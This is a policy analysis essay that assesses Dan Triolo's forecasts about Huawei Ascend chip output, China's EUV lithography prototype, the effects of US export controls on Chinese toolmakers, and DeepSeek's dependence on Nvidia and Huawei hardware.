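In *Innovation under Pressure*, Triolo wrote that a wafer had room for about sixty Ascend chips. On a standard 300 mm wafer, that implies a die of about 850 mm² (70,686/850 − 942/41.2 ≈ 60), which is plausible for a big AI processor because it is close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The 910B may well be smaller. If its die were 650 mm², for instance, about 83 would fit on a wafer.

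At a 40 percent yield, 24 of the sixty candidate dies on a wafer work. Making a million working dies a year would then take about 42,000 wafers, or 3,500 a month. The next table shows the output of 42,000 wafers at other yields.

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Working dies per year | Processors, if each needs two dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 20% | 12 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
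| Under 17% | Fewer than 10 | Under 420,000 | Under 210,000 |

The last column matters because some Ascend models, such as the 910C, combine two dies in one processor. Triolo did not say whether he meant a million dies or a million finished processors. A million dies would make 500,000 two-die processors, before any packaging losses.

The bottom row uses Triolo's figure from 2026, which is lower than the bad yield he described for the summer of 2024. Perhaps the later figure refers to a chip that is harder to make. Otherwise, either yields fell or 40 percent was too optimistic.

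Yield probably isn't the only limit on output. In February 2024, Triolo passed on an estimate that SMIC's ASML machines could let it add about 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. Even with ten working dies per wafer, making a million dies a year would take about 8,300 wafers a month. If the estimate was roughly right, SMIC had room to make several million a year, unless phone chips took up most of the capacity or memory ran short. The estimate may also have been much too high.

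No reliable count of Ascend output in 2025 or 2026 is public, so the forecast of a million remains unproven. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not make enough to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Around the same time, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that Ascend now outsold Nvidia in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). That may be true, but Nvidia's sales in China are so restricted that Huawei could outsell it there with a modest number of chips.

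### How good are they, and who made the parts?

Huawei planned to offer computing on clusters of its Ascend 950 chips to cloud customers in China from 30 September 2026 and abroad from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). It brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, to early 2027. Huawei says each 960 chip has about twice the performance of its predecessor, according to the Russian trade publication Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026).

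The Council on Foreign Relations had estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Doubling the power of Huawei's best chip would be real progress, but Nvidia's best would still be about two and a half times as powerful, even if Nvidia made no improvements. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, which makes its chip shortage a bigger problem.

Past Ascend chips are also poor evidence of what China can make by itself. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a system with Ascend 910B chips and suggested that TSMC had manufactured them. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, may have ordered them on Huawei's behalf, though Triolo says the companies deny this. In November, TSMC apparently told Chinese customers it would stop making AI chips for them at 7 nm and below.

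If TechInsights was right, counting Ascend chips overstates SMIC's output, and the performance of some 910Bs partly reflects TSMC's manufacturing. Huawei could keep using TSMC dies after deliveries stopped, so a later Ascend processor is not proof of Chinese production unless someone has identified the die inside.

Memory raises the same difficulty. Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung in 2024, before Washington restricted it that December. A processor with a Chinese-made die and Samsung memory is useful, but Huawei can make only as many as its memory stock allows. Triolo thought the stocks might last for some time and could not say where advanced Chinese HBM would come from. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, did not then appear able to go beyond HBM2E, an early generation, without violating US controls.

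Stockpiles can last until a domestic replacement is ready, as they did for Huawei's phones. The Mate 60 probably used old South Korean flash memory, and less than a year later the Pura 70 apparently used YMTC's. HBM is harder to replace because the manufacturer has to connect the stacked chips vertically. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) includes in-house memory among Huawei's efforts to narrow the gap with Nvidia. But "in-house" could mean only that Huawei designs the memory, and the term doesn't specify who makes the DRAM or how much of it there is.

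Triolo's forecast for AI chips in 2025 was too optimistic if "largely domestically produced" includes the memory. It was more accurate for the processors, though the suspected TSMC dies make it hard to say how accurate.

### The EUV prototype

Triolo was well informed about EUV. In November 2024, he wrote that industry observers believed a Chinese prototype was already being tested at an unknown location. He expected it to generate light with laser-produced plasma, as ASML's machines do, and he expected Huawei to lead the work.

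Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) later confirmed that a prototype existed and that Huawei had a central role. Its sources described a machine in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory, completed in early 2025 by a team that included former ASML engineers. The machine generates EUV light and nearly fills a factory floor. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved.

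But the machine had not produced a working chip by December 2025. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main difficulty was the optics, because the team could not get mirrors as good as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The prototype also contained parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. It is impressive reverse engineering, but China could not yet build it in quantity from its own parts.

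Triolo's dates were conditional. He wrote that if the system came together in 2026, trial production could begin that year and volume production for devices such as Huawei's phones could follow by 2027. He warned readers to treat such judgments with caution. His prediction would not be false if the system failed to come together in 2026, but meeting that condition is most of the difficulty, because China has been struggling to make the light, optics and other parts work together.

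His schedule was also much faster than ASML's. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines appeared in 2019. On Triolo's dates, China would have gone from a prototype to volume production in about two years. China should be quicker than ASML, since it has former ASML engineers and knows the method works, but it would have had to be about nine times as quick.

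News from October 2026 did not make his dates more plausible. Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup, unveiled a prototype light source, saying that 90 percent of the components were Chinese and that it would be ready for sale in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found the light source's reported performance far below what commercial production requires. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean expert quoted in the article, said that China had announced a less advanced lithography machine a few years earlier and that he had "yet to hear of it being used in mass production".

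Triolo's looser forecast from February 2024, of some success in commercial EUV production between 2027 and 2030, can still come true. The Shenzhen team would have to meet the government's 2028 target or come close, then reach commercial production within about two years. Low and colleagues, who base their estimate on ASML's history, expect large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s at the earliest. One company's history is limited evidence for a forecast, but even if the Chinese effort moved twice as fast as ASML's, counting from the 2025 prototype, it would not produce commercial chips until about 2034.

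## Did the controls speed up self-reliance, and did they slow Chinese AI?

The controls probably sped up the growth of Chinese toolmakers, though China had been trying to build them up since long before. Chinese AI models have stayed within months of the best American ones, but Chinese companies have far less computing power.

### What China was already doing

In 2006, a Chinese state science plan called for self-sufficiency in chips. In 2014 and 2015, the government launched much larger programmes, which have since channelled an estimated $150 billion of public money into the industry. Gregory Allen lists some of the 2015 targets in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Chinese toolmakers were to supply 30 percent of the equipment for 20–14 nm production and make immersion DUV machines by 2025, and make EUV machines by 2030. The toolmaker Naura alone received $1.3 billion in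 state support in 2021.

Triolo thinks these plans mattered less than they appear to. In *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, he called the targets "wildly unrealistic" and wrote that Chinese chip companies largely ignored them. Chinese experts had told him in unofficial talks that companies preferred to use the best tools available.

The results partly support Triolo. According to another CSIS analysis, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, Chinese toolmakers made little headway at home through 2021 because few fabs wanted their machines. The Chinese government aimed for domestic chips to meet 70 percent of the country's demand by the end of 2025, but they met about 30 percent. Subsidies had created suppliers but not enough customers for them, and the controls plausibly helped those suppliers find buyers.

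Allen's main objection is that Chinese toolmakers grew quickly both before and after the controls. Research spending at the eight largest listed toolmakers grew somewhat more slowly after 2021. He also points out that China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without any US export controls. That is a good reason not to credit the controls with all of the toolmakers' growth, but Allen acknowledges that chipmaking tools are far more complex than solar equipment.

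He also describes how, in 2019, YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full time on replacing American technology. No significant US controls applied to YMTC then, but it feared they would. Comparing the years before and after October 2022 misses part of the effect of US policy, because some companies had started reacting years earlier.

### What the market shares show

Fuller's *Tech War or Phony War?* (2023) gives earlier figures for deposition tools, using data from an unnamed investment bank. The table lists them beside estimates for China's whole equipment market.

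| Period | Chinese toolmakers' share | Market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8.5% | Deposition tools bought by Chinese foundries | Fuller |
| January–October 2022 | 25% | Deposition tools bought by Chinese foundries | Fuller |
| Before the controls tightened | 10–15% | All chipmaking equipment | CSIS (Shivakumar and colleagues) |
| 2023 | 9.6%, or 15% by another estimate | All chipmaking equipment | CSIS (Allen) |
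| 2024 | 25% | All chipmaking equipment | CSIS (Shivakumar and colleagues) |
| 2025 | 35% | All chipmaking equipment | CSIS (Shivakumar and colleagues) |

The share of deposition tools nearly tripled before the October 2022 rules could have had much effect. Washington had already restricted Huawei and SMIC by then, so earlier US policy may still have contributed to the increase.

The jump after 2023 fits Triolo's account better, but stockpiling may exaggerate it. Chinese fabs bought foreign machines in bulk in 2023, before Dutch and Japanese restrictions took full effect, and those purchases held down the Chinese share that year. If fabs buy 10 Chinese machines and 90 foreign ones in one year, then 10 Chinese and 30 foreign ones in the next, the Chinese share rises from 10 to 25 percent even though Chinese toolmakers sold no more machines. In July 2024, ASML's chief executive expected Chinese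 customers to buy less while they installed the machines they already had.

Stockpiling is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Naura forecast that its revenue would grow by 42 to 57 percent in 2023, while China was still stockpiling foreign tools. But Shivakumar and his co-authors think the recent gains probably come mostly from older types of chip. They say the 35 percent share beats the official 30 percent target, but in Allen's account that target applied to tools for 20–14 nm production, which are harder to make.

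### Two controls that pulled in opposite directions

SMIC's progress is poor evidence that restricting machines helps China. Hogan (2023) notes in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress* that SMIC went from 14 nm to 7 nm in two years, faster than TSMC or Samsung, using imported equipment. According to Fuller, US officials licensed equipment loosely after October 2022. He says SMIC ordered machines, ostensibly for its older fabs, that only its advanced Shanghai fab could plausibly use, and that other companies bought spare parts for it. Much of his account comes from unnamed industry sources, but it would explain how SMIC kept its advanced lines running.

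Huawei's loss of TSMC differs from the restrictions on chipmaking machines, as Triolo's industry insider suggested. The loss may have helped SMIC by sending it a rich and demanding customer, while the restrictions made that customer harder to serve. Triolo tends to treat the controls as a single push towards self-reliance, which hides this difference.

### Studies with a comparison group

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an older US rule in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*. In 2006, US officials proposed restricting exports to China of 77 types of product with both civilian and military uses, but they dropped 18 before the rule took effect in 2007. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. They estimated the rule's effect by subtracting the change in the second group from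 the change in the first, which removes trends that affected both.

Research spending at the restricted firms rose by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent, relative to the comparison firms. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications for related technologies more than quadrupled. This is the best evidence for a central part of Triolo's argument, that controls make Chinese suppliers try harder. But officials considered military usefulness and whether other countries sold the same thing when they chose the 18 products, so the two groups of firms may have differed in ways the study could not fully account for.

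Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for firms on the Entity List. In *Technological Decoupling?*, they matched Chinese firms on the list with similar firms not on it and found that listing reduced both the number and the quality of patents. The entire decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. But Chinese firms in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones patented modestly more.

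Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimated that listing also cut firms' revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, without making them noticeably less solvent. They also cite several studies in which listed firms increased their research or patenting, so the evidence on innovation at the listed firms themselves is mixed.

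These results could be consistent if a firm that loses American inputs suffers while its domestic suppliers gain. Triolo describes something similar for YMTC and Naura. But none of the three studies isolates the effect of the countrywide rules of October 2022, and a supplier can earn patents without being able to make a machine that SMIC would choose over one from Applied Materials.

### Why localization and the gap can grow together

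Chinese suppliers can win more of their home market while falling further behind foreign ones. If a fab can no longer buy an American machine and installs a worse Chinese one, Chinese suppliers gain market share, but the fab's chips may get worse.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor was only 1.2 times as powerful as the original Ascend 910, while industry leaders were tripling performance with each generation. Huawei has since improved faster, but Chinese chips would still fall further behind if they doubled in performance each generation while American chips tripled. If they started at a fifth of the power of American chips, they would be at less than a seventh after one generation and about an eleventh after two, even if Huawei and its Chinese rivals took the whole home market.

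### What DeepSeek did with Nvidia's chips

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a model built on V3 to reason at length, in January 2025. Many commentators took the models' quality as proof that the controls had failed.

DeepSeek's V3 paper reports 2,788,000 chip-hours of training on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. As Allen explained in testimony to Congress, this covers only the final, successful training run. It excludes salaries, the later work on R1, and the hundreds of earlier experiments that DeepSeek learned from. The figure is a fair measure of the final run's efficiency, but it is far less than DeepSeek spent to develop the model.

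DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800 chips, whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with US rules. It compensated by changing how it divided the work among the chips, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). This fits Triolo's argument that engineers can reach the same performance by many paths, but it is no evidence of self-reliance, because the chips were American designs made in Taiwan. For the same reason, V3 does not support his February 2024 forecast that fabs such as SMIC would meet a growing part of China's demand for advanced processors, including those for training language models.

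### Did the controls simply come too late?

Defenders of the controls reply that DeepSeek benefited from early weaknesses in the rules. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the company's success partly reflects failures in how Washington first applied the controls. RAND argues that if officials had closed the gap that allowed H800 sales sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than Nvidia's H100.

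That would have made V3 harder to train, but probably not impossible. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100, so the same run would have taken roughly 19 million H20 hours. If calculation speed were the only limit, about 13,400 H20s could have finished the run in the same time as 2,000 H800s. Chinese companies at one point had more than 1.3 million H20s on order, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. The hundreds of experiments would also have taken longer, and that may have hurt DeepSeek more than a slower final run.

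Chinese companies had other ways to get Nvidia chips. Some smuggled them or used front companies. Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Loopholes* describes how Sugon, a server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2019, set up a new firm, Nettrix, which became an Nvidia partner. Others rented chips in foreign data centres, which was largely legal until the rule of November 2026. These channels make it hard to judge what the controls would have done if they had worked as intended.

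DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on shipments of advanced chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* treats the remark as a clear sign that chips were DeepSeek's main bottleneck. Liang had reason to want the bans lifted, but an executive trying to look strong would be unlikely to invent a shortage. In 2025, Wccftech's *President Trump AI Chip Export Controls* relayed a report that a shortage of Nvidia chips would make it hard for Chinese cloud companies to offer DeepSeek's planned R2 model. The same report said Liang was unhappy with R2's performance, so chips were not the model's only problem.

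The shortage persisted in October 2026. Shan and Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Triolo distrusts SemiAnalysis, but on this point it agrees with DeepSeek's founder.

### From Nvidia to Ascend

Chinese chips have done better at inference (running a finished model for users) than at training, as Feng wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* in June 2026. Inference is easier to spread over many chips, while training requires thousands of chips to exchange results for weeks. DeepSeek's researchers rated Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60 percent of an H100's performance, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* from the Council on Foreign Relations.

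That month, the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 910Cs had post-trained DeepSeek's largest V4 model, as James reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training adjusts a model after pretraining, a much longer stage in which the model gains most of its knowledge. In July, a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a detailed account of similar work. With existing open-source settings, the chips used only 11.67 percent of their theoretical capacity for useful calculation. The team raised this to 34.22 percent, partly by rewriting the slowest low-level code.

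That is a real advance, but pretraining the same model would be a much bigger job. A common rule of thumb puts the calculation needed at

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers a model learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's own paper, gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the largest version, which makes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If a 910C can perform 750 trillion operations a second at best and achieves 34 percent of that, 1,000 of them would need more than 14 months. Ten thousand would need about six weeks, assuming they worked together as efficiently, which is hard to achieve.

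Software is another obstacle. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, had only some of the features of the Nvidia version. But three months later, Shan and Patel called Huawei's software "already mature and well developed". By then DeepSeek had released several of its own tools for Ascend. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028.

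DeepSeek has already moved some of its work to Huawei's Ascend chips. On 1 December 2026, it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on these chips for customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other companies that run large models every day can now copy its methods. DeepSeek said its own operations had proved that Ascend could provide inference to the highest standards, as Chu reported for the state-run Global Times in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

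Training a leading model from scratch on Ascend would be much stronger evidence for Triolo. DeepSeek plans to do this with its next model, V5, according to unnamed industry sources in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li names the Ascend 950 as the main chip in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. A competitive V5 trained this way would show that China can train a strong model on processors it designed, though some of their parts, or the machines that made them, may still be foreign.

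### A small gap in models and a large one in computing power

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates a gap of three to six months for the reasoning of the model it describes.

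These comparisons cover only released models. The leading American labs have stronger ones in-house, so the true gap is probably larger, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally strong models. Even so, V3 came out almost two years ago. If its success had depended mainly on chips bought before the rules tightened, Chinese models should have fallen much further behind by now.

The gap in computing power is much larger, though hard to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) concluded from a comparison with an outside estimate that its database covered only 10 to 20 percent of China's computing performance. A better guide is Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei would make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei has Chinese competitors, including Alibaba, which has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI chips, but these are said to be comparable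 to Nvidia's weak H20. American companies can buy Nvidia's best chips freely, so the United States almost certainly has several times as much AI computing power as China.

Beijing shares responsibility for the shortage with Washington. In November, it was still holding back the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which together had about three times the computing power of all 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered.

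A country can have much less computing power and still produce models that are nearly as good. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from what American models can already do, which saves them many failed experiments. They have also made models that need less computation to run. With very long texts, the largest version of DeepSeek's V4 needs 27 percent as much computation for each new token as the company's previous model, V3.2. But having few chips still limits how many users a company can serve and how many ideas it can try at once, and benchmark scores do not measure either limit.

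Triolo's view is therefore well supported if he means that the controls have not kept China from building models close to the frontier. But the controls may still have slowed Chinese companies, which might have drawn level or moved ahead without them. The three-month gap does not show how large the gap would otherwise have been.
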